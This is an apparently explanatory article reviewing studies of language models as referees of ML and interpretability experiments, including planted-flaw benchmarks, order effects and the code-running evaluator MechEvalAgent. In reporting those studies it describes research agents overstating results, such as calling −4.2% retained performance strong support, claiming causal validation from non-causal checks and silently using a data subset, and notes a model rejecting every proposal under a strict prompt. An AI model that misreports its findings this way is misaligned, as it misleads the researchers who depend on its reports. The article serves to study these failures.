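| Confounded comparison (20.5% of pairs) | Changes a second factor along with the one under test |
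| Blocked mechanism | Removes the situation in which the mechanism under test would help |
| Measurement mismatch | Uses a metric or baseline that doesn't fit the claim |
| Unfair comparison | Gives one method more tuning, more information or a friendlier scoring rule |
| Unmet theoretical prerequisite (7.8%) | Breaks a condition that a theorem or guarantee relies on |
| Data leakage (2.8%) | Lets the method use information it shouldn't have, such as test data |

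Models may already be fairly good at spotting data leakage, the rarest of these flaws. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) gave several models a published paper on recognising gestures for drone rescue operations, whose training and test data weren't independent. Every model identified the problem. That is only one paper, but it suggests that a benchmark full of leakage would overstate how well models judge experiments.

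### Right in one order, wrong in the other

Each model judged every pair twice, once with the original design first and once with it second. For $N$ pairs, this gives two scores:

$$\text{per-order accuracy} = \frac{\text{correct answers}}{2N}, \qquad \text{both-orders accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs correct in both orders}}{N}$$

Random guessing would score 50% on the first and 25% on the second.

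Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 66% of the time when each order of the two designs is counted separately, but it was right in both orders on only 43% of pairs. On another 871 pairs (47%), swapping the designs changed its verdict, so it was right in only one order. It was wrong in both orders on the remaining 10% or so. Across the models, such inconsistent verdicts usually favoured whichever design came first.

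Claude Opus 5 did much better, with 77.9% in both orders. Claude Fable 5 declined to answer 7.8% of the pairs in at least one order. It scored 79.6% on the rest, or 73.5% if the refusals count as errors. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged about 69%.

Companies have released newer models since then, but nobody seems to have published their scores on this benchmark. The rise from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 suggests that these newer models could score higher still. But part of that rise may be an artefact if the filter removed pairs that Opus 4.6 found easy.

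A model that is right in only one order might have been lucky. To check, Ebadian and colleagues took 8,781 such cases from 19 models and had Opus 4.7 compare the reasoning behind the correct answer with a description of the planted flaw. The reasoning identified the right detail and correctly explained why it did harm in 85.5% of cases overall, and in 92.0% of cases for Opus 4.6. A model defending the original design is bound to mention the changed passage, because little else differs, but it could still have explained the harm incorrectly. So Opus 4.6 could usually explain the flaw in one order, yet chose the flawed design in the other. Ebadian and colleagues have no clear explanation for this, but they suspect that reading the flawed version first distorts how a model judges the original.

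The order also affected models that got both answers right. When the original came second, several of them, especially the Opus models, reported less confidence and reasoned for longer. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported high confidence on every pair, so a journal that sent only low-confidence verdicts to a human would send none of Gemini's.

### Checking the answer key

These scores depend on the planted flaws being real. Ebadian and colleagues asked people with graduate-level training in machine learning to check 210 pairs, one person per pair. Each person first chose the sounder design without knowing which was the original. They then saw the intended flaw and decided whether it was real and serious enough to make the original clearly better. After weighting the sample to match the benchmark, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the pairs are valid (95% confidence interval 81% to 91%).

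Validators accepted only 66% of the reviewed pairs that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 had all failed, a lower share than overall. When they rejected a pair, it was usually because the edit changed the method without clearly making it worse. One wrote that both versions were valid choices and that the authors should probably report both. So around a third of these apparent failures may be reasonable disagreements.

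If 14% of the pairs have no real flaw, Opus 5's overall score of 77.9% is consistent with anywhere from about 74% to 91% on the pairs with a real flaw, depending on how it answered the rest.

The 86% may also be too high. The validators knew that every pair contained a planted flaw, the page highlighted the differences, and they gave their verdict after reading the explanation. Before reading it, they had chosen the original in only 123 of the 210 pairs (59%) and the flawed copy in 73. They then accepted the flaw as valid in 46 of those 73. Some of them had presumably missed a real problem, but others may have deferred to the explanation. The 59% isn't a fair measure of human ability, because the sample contained many hard pairs and the first choice was mainly meant to get validators to engage with the designs.

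The models tend to fail the same pairs, even after allowing for invalid ones. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 all failed 290 pairs, of which about 190 should be valid. If their errors were independent, three models with an average accuracy of 69% would all fail at most about 53. At least two of the three were right in both orders on 72% of the pairs, so a majority vote would probably do little better than one of them alone. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim also found correlated errors among frontier models judging chatbot responses.

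### One proposal at a time

A referee normally gets one paper, without a sound version to compare it with. Ebadian and colleagues therefore ran a second test that is closer to refereeing. A model saw a single design and rated its soundness from 0 to 100, three times. It rated the other design the same way in separate sessions, and got credit if the original had the higher average. Chance is again 50%.

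On 1,000 pairs, every model scored 4 to 19 percentage points lower than it had with the designs side by side. Opus 5 was still best at 68.8%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.6%. Ebadian and colleagues tried other prompts, including rubrics written for each item, but couldn't close the gap. A model's successes in one test were only weakly correlated with its successes in the other (0.17 to 0.26), so a good result on side-by-side comparison is weak evidence of which flaws a model would catch as a referee.

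Even 68.8% probably overstates how useful these ratings would be for screening submissions. Suppose a model gives the original 82 and the flawed copy 79. That counts as a success, but both scores fall in the 70 to 89 range that the rating scale defines as sound, so a conference with a pass mark of 70 would pass both.

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, tested the pass-or-fail decision directly. They used 1,099 proposals that Gemini 2.5 Pro had extracted from ICLR submissions, without their results. Human reviewers had given low average soundness scores to the full papers behind 458 of the proposals, and high ones to those behind the other 641. Twelve models then had to sort the proposals into the two groups. Under a standard prompt, they approved an average of 74.0% of the low-scoring proposals. A stricter prompt told them to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong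 and well justified.

| Model | Standard prompt: rejects unsound | Standard prompt: approves sound | Strict prompt: rejects unsound | Strict prompt: approves sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6% | 74.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.2% | 94.8% | 94.4% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.2% | 97.2% | 72.2% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.0% | 96.1% | 89.1% | 35.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.0% | 99.4% | 39.3% | 76.1% |
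| Average of 12 models | 26.0% | 91.8% | 80.1% | 36.2% |

On average, the strict prompt made the models reject more proposals but did not help them tell good ones from bad ones. The mean of the two success rates was 58.9% with the standard prompt and 58.2% with the strict one, where random guessing would get 50%. Among individual models, Opus 4.6 improved from 62.7% to 69.3%, while GPT-5.4 fell from 69.6% to 50% because it rejected everything. Anyone who wants to use a model to screen proposals would therefore have to test it with the exact prompt they plan to use.

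These labels are less certain than those for planted flaws. The reviewers had read the whole paper, so they may have marked it down for something that isn't in the proposal. To check this, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the same text that the models saw. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. Only one researcher judged each proposal, so some of the models' apparent errors may be the researcher's.

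The models did take the methods into account to some extent. In 100 of the sound proposals, Ho and colleagues replaced the datasets and metrics with ones from a different field, so the experiments no longer related to the hypothesis. GPT-5.4 approved 77% of the originals but only 1% of the altered versions. A model that catches such an obvious mismatch can still miss the much smaller flaws that invalidate real papers.

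Looking up related research helped somewhat. At a pass mark of 8 out of 10, ScholarEval, which retrieves earlier papers before scoring an idea, approved 73.3% of the sound proposals it could cover well and 65.7% of the unsound ones. At lower pass marks, it approved almost everything.

### Why models choose the flawed design

Ebadian and colleagues read the models' reasoning in cases where the models had preferred the flawed copy. They describe seven patterns of error but don't say how common each one is.

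Models sometimes treat specific detail as a sign of rigour. In one pair, the flawed design used captions that leaked information to the method. The model identified the leak but called it minor, and preferred this design because it disclosed the leak while the original left the procedure unspecified. Disclosure makes a flaw easier to find, but an experiment that chooses and tests a direction on the same prompts is still flawed even if the paper reports this.

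Models also treated common practice as evidence of validity. In a pair about reinforcement learning from images, a model favoured the flawed design because it followed what others in the field do, and criticised the original for being less standard. This could be a particular problem in interpretability, where some conventions, such as corrupting prompts with noise, are disputed.

Models can also make the related error of repeating the justification given for a flaw. For example, an edit might limit a baseline's size "to ensure a fair comparison" while leaving it far smaller than the method it is compared with. A model that accepts that justification will count the restriction as a strength. Other models applied a valid methodological principle backwards, or relied on a false memory of the original paper.

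Sometimes a model contradicted itself when the order of the two designs changed. One flawed design left certain failures out of its win rate. The model called this a red flag when the original design came first, but praised it for isolating the effect under study when the original came second. Both arguments were fluent, and an author who saw only one would have no reason to suspect that the model had also argued the opposite.

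The models also often criticised both designs and found the decisive flaw, but failed to recognise that it mattered most. Ho and colleagues found the same problem when models assessed a proposal for a speech model that would train on sound and video but need only one of them in use. The proposal hypothesised partly that the model would need fewer computing resources to run, but none of its listed metrics measured this. GPT-5.4 called the omission important but still rated the proposal highly rigorous, citing its varied tasks and standard metrics. Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the missing measurements might be "implicitly covered".

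So for a gate, the written comments may be more useful than the verdict. A human editor who read GPT-5.4's review would learn that nobody planned to measure the cost, while an automatic system that used only the rating would approve the proposal. But someone then has to read the comments and decide which ones matter, which is much of the work the model was supposed to save.

### Telling the model what to look for

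If models often notice a flaw and then underrate it, a better question might help. Ebadian and colleagues tried four variations on 896 pairs that at least one of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 had failed:

1. Tell the model that one design contains a deliberate flaw, and ask which.
2. Also name the type of flaw, such as "confounded comparison".
3. Say nothing about a flaw, but provide three reviewers' critiques of each design, sorted by severity.
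4. Combine all of these.

In the reported results, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both improved when told that there was a flaw, and naming its type brought the largest further gain. The separate critiques also helped, especially for Opus 4.7, which did best with all the help combined. Gemini did not improve further once it was told the type.

Some of the improvement could be chance, because Ebadian and colleagues picked these pairs partly because a model had answered them wrong once, and it might get a few right on a second try. But the effects were substantial and fit the evidence from the models' reasoning. In many of these cases, the models seem to have had the knowledge they needed.

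It is less clear how much of this gain a real referee could get, because nobody can tell a referee which flaw a new paper contains. Asking about each type of flaw in turn ("Does anything else change along with the factor under test?") might help, as the detailed instructions described earlier helped GPT-5.5 find more planted errors. But every pair in the benchmark contains a flaw, so these experiments don't measure how often the same questions would lead a model to object to a sound design. GPT-5.4's reaction to the strict prompt is a reason to measure that rate before relying on the questions.

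The separate critiques are easier to use in practice because they don't require knowing the answer. An editor could have several models criticise a paper independently and then ask another to weigh the criticisms. This addresses the step where the models most often seemed to fail, although the published test still gave the models two designs to compare.

On 1,000 pairs, every model with adjustable reasoning effort also became more accurate as it used more tokens, with smaller gains at the high end. The choice of model mattered more than the effort setting. Opus 5 at its lowest setting matched or beat most other models at their best.

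### The same flaw in a patching experiment

No published benchmark appears to test whether models can find invalid patching designs planted in interpretability research. The example below shows what a pair of sound and flawed experiments might look like when the flaw is a confounded comparison.

Suppose researchers want to know whether layer 16 of GPT-2 XL matters more than other layers for recalling which city a landmark is in. Their proposal might read:

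> We will corrupt each prompt by replacing the landmark with another one. We will then restore one layer's activations at a time and compare the patching scores of all 48 layers.

The flawed copy adds one sentence:

> For layer 16, we will reuse the scores from our pilot study, which followed standard practice and corrupted the landmark with random noise.

The addition is about as long as a typical edit in *Tampered ML*. It is specific and cites standard practice, and reusing a pilot study to save computing time sounds sensible. But layer 16 now differs from the other layers in both its position in the network and its method of corruption. Zhang and Nanda found that noise can make the peak in a patching experiment several times higher than word swaps do. If layer 16 had the largest effect, the researchers couldn't tell whether the layer or the noise was responsible. They could fix this by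 running layer 16 with word swaps as well.

A model that saw both versions would only have to consider the sentence that differs. Given the flawed version alone, it would have to realise that the two kinds of corruption aren't interchangeable and that this undermines the main comparison. It might well mention the inconsistency as a minor weakness and approve the design.

Writing more pairs like this wouldn't be hard. Lan and colleagues list common pitfalls of several interpretability methods and ways to avoid them. For patching, they warn about the choice of corrupted prompt and recommend testing on several sets of prompts. Reversing any of this advice in a sound design could produce the flawed version. Getting experts to agree that the flawed version is clearly worse would be harder, because researchers still disagree about some of these methods, as the dispute over Makelov and colleagues'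 patching results shows.

The closest evidence from interpretability concerns models that design tests. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), agents received a circuit that researchers had already located in a transformer and had to explain what its components do. Agents built on stronger models usually proposed explanations with some support from the evidence. They had more trouble confirming those explanations, mostly because their plans left out necessary tests or their code failed. An agent that omits a necessary test from its own plan may also fail to notice when someone else's plan omits one, but the study didn't ask agents to judge other people's experiments.

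## Does running the code make a model a better referee?

So far, the model referees have mostly had only the text of a paper or proposal. Some errors in interpretability research show up only in the code, so a referee that can read and run it should catch more of them. In a 2026 ICML paper, Bai and colleagues tested this on interpretability research with MechEvalAgent, the automated evaluator mentioned earlier. MechEvalAgent runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

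### What MechEvalAgent checks

For each piece of research, MechEvalAgent gets:

- a plan with the goal, the hypothesis and the intended method
- the code and data
- a walkthrough that explains the code and how to run it
- the final report

If an AI agent did the research, MechEvalAgent also receives the prompt that people gave that agent. For human-written papers, Bai and colleagues extracted the plan and report from the paper.

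Several specialised agents then work through 23 pass-or-fail items.

| Part | Items | What the research must do to pass (examples) | Runs code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 9 | Conclusions match the recorded results, the code carries out every step of the plan, and the main results come with error bars or statistical tests | No |
| Reproducibility | 11 | The code runs and computes what the authors describe, and a replication gets within 5% of the original results | Yes |
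| Generalizability | 3 | The finding holds for at least one example on a new model, and for at least one on new data | Yes |

For the replication, a fresh session of the same model repeats the experiment from the plan and code. It can't see the report, so it can't copy the conclusions. Another agent compares the new results with the original ones.

MechEvalAgent evaluates each item three times and passes it only if all three runs do. This rule catches more real failures but also fails more sound items. Suppose each run independently misses a real failure 40% of the time and wrongly fails a sound item 5% of the time. All three runs would miss the failure only 0.4³ ≈ 6% of the time, but at least one would fail the sound item 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14% of the time. Some extra strictness was useful, because the evaluator sometimes departed from its instructions and tended to pass items when the checklist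 was ambiguous.

The last column of the table matters most for causal claims. Coherence questions include whether a conclusion follows from the results, and even the full version of MechEvalAgent only reads the code and its saved output to answer them.

### How often it agreed with experts

Bai and colleagues evaluated 30 research outputs. In ten, an AI agent tried to replicate a known finding, such as the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small. In another ten, an agent studied an open question, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The last ten were repositories by human researchers. Some of the replicated circuits are so well known that a model might remember them, so *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* left the name-completion circuit out of one of its measures.

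MechEvalAgent found a reproducibility failure in 93% of the outputs, a coherence failure in 80%, and a generalizability failure in only 10%. The most common coherence failure was missing error bars or significance tests, which affected all 20 of the agents' studies and four of the human repositories.

Human experts went through the same checklist, and MechEvalAgent agreed with them on more than 80% of the items in each part. It caught 67 of the 87 failures the experts found (77%) and reported 51 others. The paper's breakdown by category implies different totals, with 69 of 86 caught and 68 others reported. Of those 68, 52 concerned reproducibility and only 12 coherence.

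Two restricted versions of MechEvalAgent show what the code contributed. The table gives their agreement with the experts.

| Version | Coherence | Reproducibility | Generalizability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 89.3% | 80.6% | 81.1% |
| Reads the code but can't run it | not tested | 57.2% | 20.0% |
| Reads only the report | 84.7% | 26.4% | 24.4% |

Bai and colleagues summarise this as a fall to about 45% on average when the evaluator loses access to the code or can't run it. But almost none of the fall was in coherence, partly because missing error bars, which are easy to spot in a report, made up about half of the coherence failures. The report-only version did have one serious blind spot, which was code that departed from the plan. It never failed an output for this, while the full version failed 23% of the outputs.

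The large drops in the other two columns are harder to interpret, because the checklist has no option for "can't tell". An evaluator that can't try a finding on a new model still has to answer pass or fail, and the restricted versions usually answered fail. Without running code, MechEvalAgent failed 87–90% of the outputs on each generalizability item, compared with 3–10% for the full version. The experts found only three generalizability failures in the whole set, so a restricted version that passed every item by default would have agreed with them over 90% of the time on these items.

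Reproducibility has the same problem. The published averages imply that the experts marked about 42 of 300 items as failures. An evaluator that passed every item would have agreed with them on about 86% of items, more than MechEvalAgent's 80.6%, while catching no failures. So the share of known failures that MechEvalAgent caught (77%) is more informative than its agreement rate. Bai and colleagues don't report that share for the restricted versions, so we don't know how many of these failures it would have caught without running the code.

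The experts' judgements are also a limited standard. All three experts co-wrote the paper, and only one of them assessed each output, so we can't tell how often two experts would have agreed. They gave each part of MechEvalAgent's written assessments an average rating of at least 4.7 out of 5, but they were rating their own system. Using the same checklist made the comparison fair, but neither side was scored on problems the checklist leaves out.

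No independent panel has checked the additional issues. Some are clearly real, but others have little to do with whether a finding is true. MechEvalAgent failed 19 outputs for redundant code, often because an agent had copied a block instead of writing a reusable function. The experts disagreed with most of these failures, so redundant code probably accounts for a quarter to a third of the additional issues. When Bai and colleagues counted a failure only if at least two of the three runs reported it, overall agreement rose to 89.4%, so many of the disputed failures must have come from a single run.

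### Which failures needed the code

In the attempt to replicate the name-completion circuit, the research agent tested its circuit by calculating

$$\text{performance retained} = 100 \times \frac{\text{mean logit difference with the circuit}}{\text{logit difference of the full model}}$$

The result was −4.2%. If the full model scored the right name 3 logits above the wrong one, the circuit would have scored it about 0.13 logits below. The agent nevertheless wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis. Bai and colleagues treat the −4.2% as part of the reported evidence, so a careful referee could have caught this contradiction from the text alone.

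Another agent studied how a model handles questions that it can't answer from the context. It claimed to have found an important circuit, but ablating this circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components. The agent had computed this number during its own validation, so a referee only needed to read it and understand what it meant for the claim. If the agent hadn't run the comparison, a referee would have had to run it.

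The third case is the validation code mentioned earlier, which only checked whether a circuit's components were on the agent's starting list. Any circuit drawn from that list would pass, including a random one. A referee could not have learned this from a report stating that the circuit had passed validation, but reading the code was enough. Running it would have produced another pass, which a careless referee might have counted as confirmation.

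Running the code made more of a difference in a study of how a model completes acronyms. The research agent reported a logit correlation of 0.66 as a measure of how well its circuit worked, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72 when it repeated the experiment. The original code used only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention. A referee could have spotted this in the code, but would have needed the rerun to learn how much it changed the result. MechEvalAgent found the discrepancy in all three runs, while the human expert reported no problem.

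The paper describes several other cases:

| Research | Problem | Found by | How to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing concepts from a model (human repository) | No code for two reported experiments, one on probing and one on attacks | Both | Compare the paper with the files |
| Tracking characters' beliefs (human repository) | A notebook file is invalid | Both | Try to open it |
| Instructions in several languages (AI agent) | A neuron's reported support of +0.13 came from the translation task alone, not the average over the full task | Human | Trace the number to its source |
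| Circuits for uncertainty (AI agent) | The expert objected to an unexplained switch to GPT-2 Medium, but the code switched only if another model failed to load | MechEvalAgent corrected the expert | Read the code |

Most of these cases required someone to compare a claim with the code or its recorded results, and only a few required running anything.

### Reading code and running it in other research

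Evidence from machine learning in general also suggests that reading the code and logs helps a lot. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether Gemini 2.5 Flash could detect four kinds of flaw in projects by two AI research systems. The flaws included training on test data and selectively reporting the experiments that did best on the test set. Half of the projects for each flaw contained it, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model didn't run anything, but it was right 74.0% of the time when it had the code and logs as well as the paper, compared with 51.4% with the paper alone.

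Part of this gap comes from how they built the test. To create projects that trained on test data, they edited the code and logs of existing ones, so the papers may have contained no trace of the flaw. But flaws that a paper doesn't reveal also occur without being planted. In one project, a research system evaluated its method on a subset of the data without saying so in the paper, much like the agent that used only 20 acronyms. Even with the code and logs, Gemini also reported a flaw in 30% of the projects that didn't contain it.

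In *FactReview*, Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) measured what running the code adds. Their GPT-5.5 system splits a paper into claims, checks each against the literature, code and experimental design, and runs the code where it can. They tested it on 300 papers from machine learning and other fields, and measured how often it labelled a claim "supported" when human annotators had found a problem with it.

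| Change to the system | Papers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't run code | 28 with code | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| Don't check the experimental design | 300 | 6.8% | 12.7% |
| Let a language model assign the final labels instead of fixed rules | 300 | 6.8% | 12.4% |

Running code had the smallest effect, but the system got usable evidence from it for only 8 of the 28 papers. For the others, the obstacles included missing files, incompatible software and crashes. If the whole 1.5-point difference came from those eight papers, and problem claims were spread evenly across the 28, the effect there would be about 1.5 × 28/8 ≈ 5 points. So when running the code yields usable evidence, it may help nearly as much as checking the design.

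Running the code should work more often in interpretability, where experiments are usually easier to run. MechEvalAgent had unresolved trouble restoring the software environment for only one of its 30 outputs.

The last row of the table also matters for a gate. Given the same evidence and the full decision rules, the language model still accepted nearly twice as many problem claims as a program that applied those rules mechanically. This fits the earlier finding that models often notice a flaw and then underrate it. Running the code can't fix that, because it only gives the model more evidence to weigh.

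### Why a successful rerun doesn't make a claim valid

A referee who reruns an experiment can check whether the same procedure gives the same number again, but not whether the authors have interpreted that number correctly. In the tiny network described earlier, patching along the misleading direction gives the same output every time, so a paper based on it could pass every replication check even though the effect travels through a dormant unit.

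Rerunning the code would also reproduce other failures described earlier, such as a peak exaggerated by noisy prompts or the full effect of restoring one of two redundant heads. In Lin and Liu's terms, a rerun confirms the validation score but does not test the identification assumptions.

Testing a finding on a new model doesn't solve this either. A search that finds a misleading direction in one network may well find a similar one in another, and two networks can both have backup heads. MechEvalAgent's test is also easy to pass, because one successful example is enough and the agent gets up to three tries to find a suitable model or dataset. A finding that held by luck in half of all new settings would pass 1 − 0.5³ ≈ 88% of evaluations if the agent could stop at its first success. Sometimes the agent tested only a very general version of the finding, such as whether the early layers of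 another model played the same role, and the human experts thought this wasn't enough.

A failed rerun doesn't show that a claim is false, either. The acronym study failed the replication check because 0.72 is more than 5% away from 0.66, but the new result was better for the circuit than the original. An invalid notebook stops a referee from checking a claim, but it isn't evidence against the claim.

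The published checklist has no item on whether the authors patched in both directions, compared their circuit with random ones or ruled out a confound. The closest items cover whether the authors justified their conclusions and whether tests confirmed what each component does. An author could satisfy the second item with a weak test. Tan describes agents that claimed causal validation but had used non-causal checks. For example, an agent might observe that a head attends to the right name and call this proof that the head causes the answer.

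Only one of the 30 outputs failed MechEvalAgent's item on whether the conclusions match the recorded results, while about half of the claims examined in Joshi and colleagues' pilot study went beyond what the method behind them could support. The two evaluations covered different papers, but they also differed in whether they checked claims against the reported results or against the limits of the method. The earlier claim that a model "encodes" sentiment could pass MechEvalAgent's item as long as the paper reported the probe's accuracy correctly.

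### Running a different experiment

Access to the code is more useful for causal questions when the referee changes the experiment. Yue and colleagues' system did this for a paper on generating 3D city scenes from text instructions. It found in the code that the program chose from a set of predefined descriptions after receiving the user's instruction. It then ran the program on the same scene with the same random seed and two instructions, "university campus" and "industrial district". Both times, the program passed identical descriptions to the component that draws the textures. This is strong evidence that the instruction didn't control the textures in that scene, and rerunning the program with only the original instruction would not have shown it. A single model call that could read the paper and code documentation but not run anything had labelled the claim "supported".

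A model referee could test interpretability claims in the same way. Given the code for a patching experiment, it could patch in the reverse direction, ablate random sets of heads, or remove the part of a patch that works through a dormant path.

Choosing the right test is harder. MechEvalAgent designs new experiments only to check whether findings generalise. In *MechEvalAgent*, a post about an early version, Bai, Holtzman and Tan (2025) wrote that the component responsible for this "often misses the point". They also listed how to evaluate the evaluator as an unsolved question. One way would be to give it repositories in which every result replicates but some of the causal claims are wrong, for example because a patch works through a dormant path. A useful referee would run the experiments that expose the wrong claims, without flagging the sound ones.

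## Do models check the experiment or remember the answer?

A model referee's training data may already include the conclusion of the paper under review. For example, descriptions of the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small probably appear many times in the training data of current models. If a model approves a new paper on that circuit, it may do so because the experiments are good or just because the conclusion matches its training data.

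The best evidence on this question comes from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026), in which a model did the research instead of refereeing it. The researchers gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of circuits from six published analyses and asked it to work out what each component did. Two of the circuits complete names, in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The other four compare years, complete acronyms, recall an object's colour and track which box holds which object.

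The agent could inspect attention patterns, patch activations and use the logit lens, which translates a component's output into the next words it would favour. For each component, it proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and revised, making about 14 tool calls on average. Claude then sorted the components into groups that seemed to do the same job. The researchers compared the results with the published analyses in three ways:

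- **Component descriptions:** GPT-5 read the agent's description of a component and picked the closest published description from that circuit. The score is the share of components it matched to the right one.
- **Group descriptions:** GPT-5 did the same for the description of each group, and the score is the average share of the group's components that this put in the right place.
- **Group membership:** This is the share of components that fall in corresponding groups under the best possible pairing of the agent's groups with the experts'. It needs no judge.

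The agent did fairly well on all three, though it seldom matched the experts perfectly. But a much simpler baseline did about as well. In it, Claude read a fixed batch of results for ten prompts and described each component in a single pass, without designing any experiments. The agent had tested its explanations on new sentences, for example by replacing "gave" with other verbs, but a score based on the final answer doesn't reflect those tests.

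### What the models already knew

When the researchers asked Claude to describe the name-completion circuit from memory, it cited the original paper and listed heads by number. For five of the paper's six groups, it correctly placed all 16 heads, and its only mistake was adding two others to one group. GPT-5, the judge, recalled less. It identified two of the three name movers but wrongly credited the analysis to Anthropic.

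The agent's work didn't reveal this. Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the paper's terminology. It also made mistakes about a circuit it could largely recite, so an imperfect score doesn't rule out memorisation.

Claude wrote that it didn't know the published box-tracking circuit, but it guessed an algorithm broadly like the published one. There are few sensible ways to find what is in a given box, and a model can guess one from general knowledge of transformers without running an experiment. Removing famous circuits from a test would therefore not be enough to show that a model relies on the evidence.

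Some of the published answers were also doubtful. Researchers had labelled head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but across 150 passages of ordinary text, it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. The label came from work on name completion, so the head may behave more consistently on that task. In the box-tracking circuit, the labels are doubtful even on the task they came from. Researchers had labelled 40 heads "value fetchers", which are supposed to attend to the object in the right box and copy it. On 500 examples of the task, 28 of the 40 attended most to the right object less than half the time, and one did so only 2% of the time. An agent that describes such a head accurately could lose points for disagreeing with the label.

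### Adding noise to the evidence

To find out how much Claude relied on its experiments, the researchers corrupted the results on the GPT-2 name-completion circuit before showing them to it. They shuffled each result and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

$$\text{shown result} = (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}$$

Claude saw the true results at α = 0 and only shuffled results at α = 1. The performance of both the agent and the single-pass baseline hardly changed up to about α = 0.7, then fell sharply. So Claude wasn't just reciting the paper from memory, because then shuffling the results would not have affected its performance.

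It is harder to explain why Claude did so well at 0.7. Suppose the logit lens originally gave "Mary" a probability of 0.8. After mixing, "Mary" keeps about 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, while a random word gets about 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. One prompt alone would be misleading, but if the random word changes from prompt to prompt while the right name always keeps about 0.24, a careful reader could find the pattern by comparing ten prompts. A model that remembered the circuit could also recognize it from a faint trace of the pattern. Both explanations predict good performance at moderate noise and a collapse when the trace disappears.

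A sharper test would give Claude one head's results labeled with another head's number. Claude would be using the evidence if it described the role that fits the results, and memory if it described the role the paper gives to the head with that number.

### Swapping heads

The researchers also propose a way to evaluate groups of heads without a published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the network's output. A head has one set of weights that determines which tokens it attends to and another that determines what it copies from them. The researchers swap each set separately and measure how far the network's next-token predictions move:

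$$\text{distance}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(D_{\text{attend}} + D_{\text{copy}}\right)$$

Each $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the predictions before and after the swap, which is 0 if nothing changes. A good grouping puts heads close to the others in their group and far from the rest. The silhouette score measures this for each head as

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is its average distance to its own group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. If $a$ = 0.1 and $b$ = 0.3, the score is 0.2/0.3 ≈ 0.67. The table gives averages over all heads. Its last column shows whether groupings with higher scores also agreed better with the experts' groups (Kendall's rank correlation, where 1 is perfect).

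| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups | Correlation with expert agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Name completion, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.51 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | 0.38 |

The experts' groups always beat random ones, so the test measures something real, but it has gaps that matter for causal claims. If backup heads take over whenever a head fails, swapping that head for any other may change little, so it could look interchangeable with heads that do something else. The test also doesn't check the descriptions. Calling the name movers "punctuation heads" would give the same score. The researchers present the test as a proof of concept.

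### A familiar conclusion can hide a bad experiment

A referee who knows the accepted answer may judge an experiment by whether it reaches that answer rather than by whether its method is sound. For example, a paper might call head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small a name mover only because it attends to the right name. The conclusion matches the literature, but the evidence shows only an association. Another paper might use careful patching to show that a head with a well-known label does something else. A referee working from memory would favor the first paper, although the second is more useful.

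A model's beliefs can override the material it is given, at least on general-knowledge questions. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, told models to grade answers against a reference answer, then replaced the reference with a false one. On science questions with a randomly chosen replacement, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The models often rejected answers that matched the false reference. The drop almost disappeared when the false reference matched what the model believed, so the models could follow the instructions in that case.

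GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% on the same kind of question, which suggests that newer models are much better at this. Changing the prompt helped less reliably. Stronger instructions reduced GPT-4o's drop in accuracy from 48.7 to 34.1 percentage points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points.

Refereeing is less clear-cut than this grading task because a referee should use background knowledge. A referee can reasonably ask for more evidence when a result contradicts several earlier ones. But the same knowledge shouldn't make a weak patching experiment look stronger, and models comparing paired experiment designs have relied on false memories of the original paper. An editor could test for this by giving a model two versions of a paper with equally strong evidence, one supporting the accepted conclusion and one contradicting it, and comparing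 the model's criticisms of the method in each.

### Networks with known circuits

Another way to avoid testing memory is to use networks whose circuits are known because somebody built them in. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. One program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "x a c x", it should output 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, a feed-forward block marks each token as "x" or not (1, 0, 0, 1), and an attention head averages the marks up to the current position, so any claim that the head does something else is false.

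Compiled networks are very different from trained ones because most of their weights are zero and every variable has its own place. Lindner and colleagues compressed them to try to make them more realistic. A compressed sorting network was still almost perfectly accurate, but it encoded target positions differently, so the original program no longer described it exactly. The researchers consider success on compiled networks a minimum requirement for an interpretability method.

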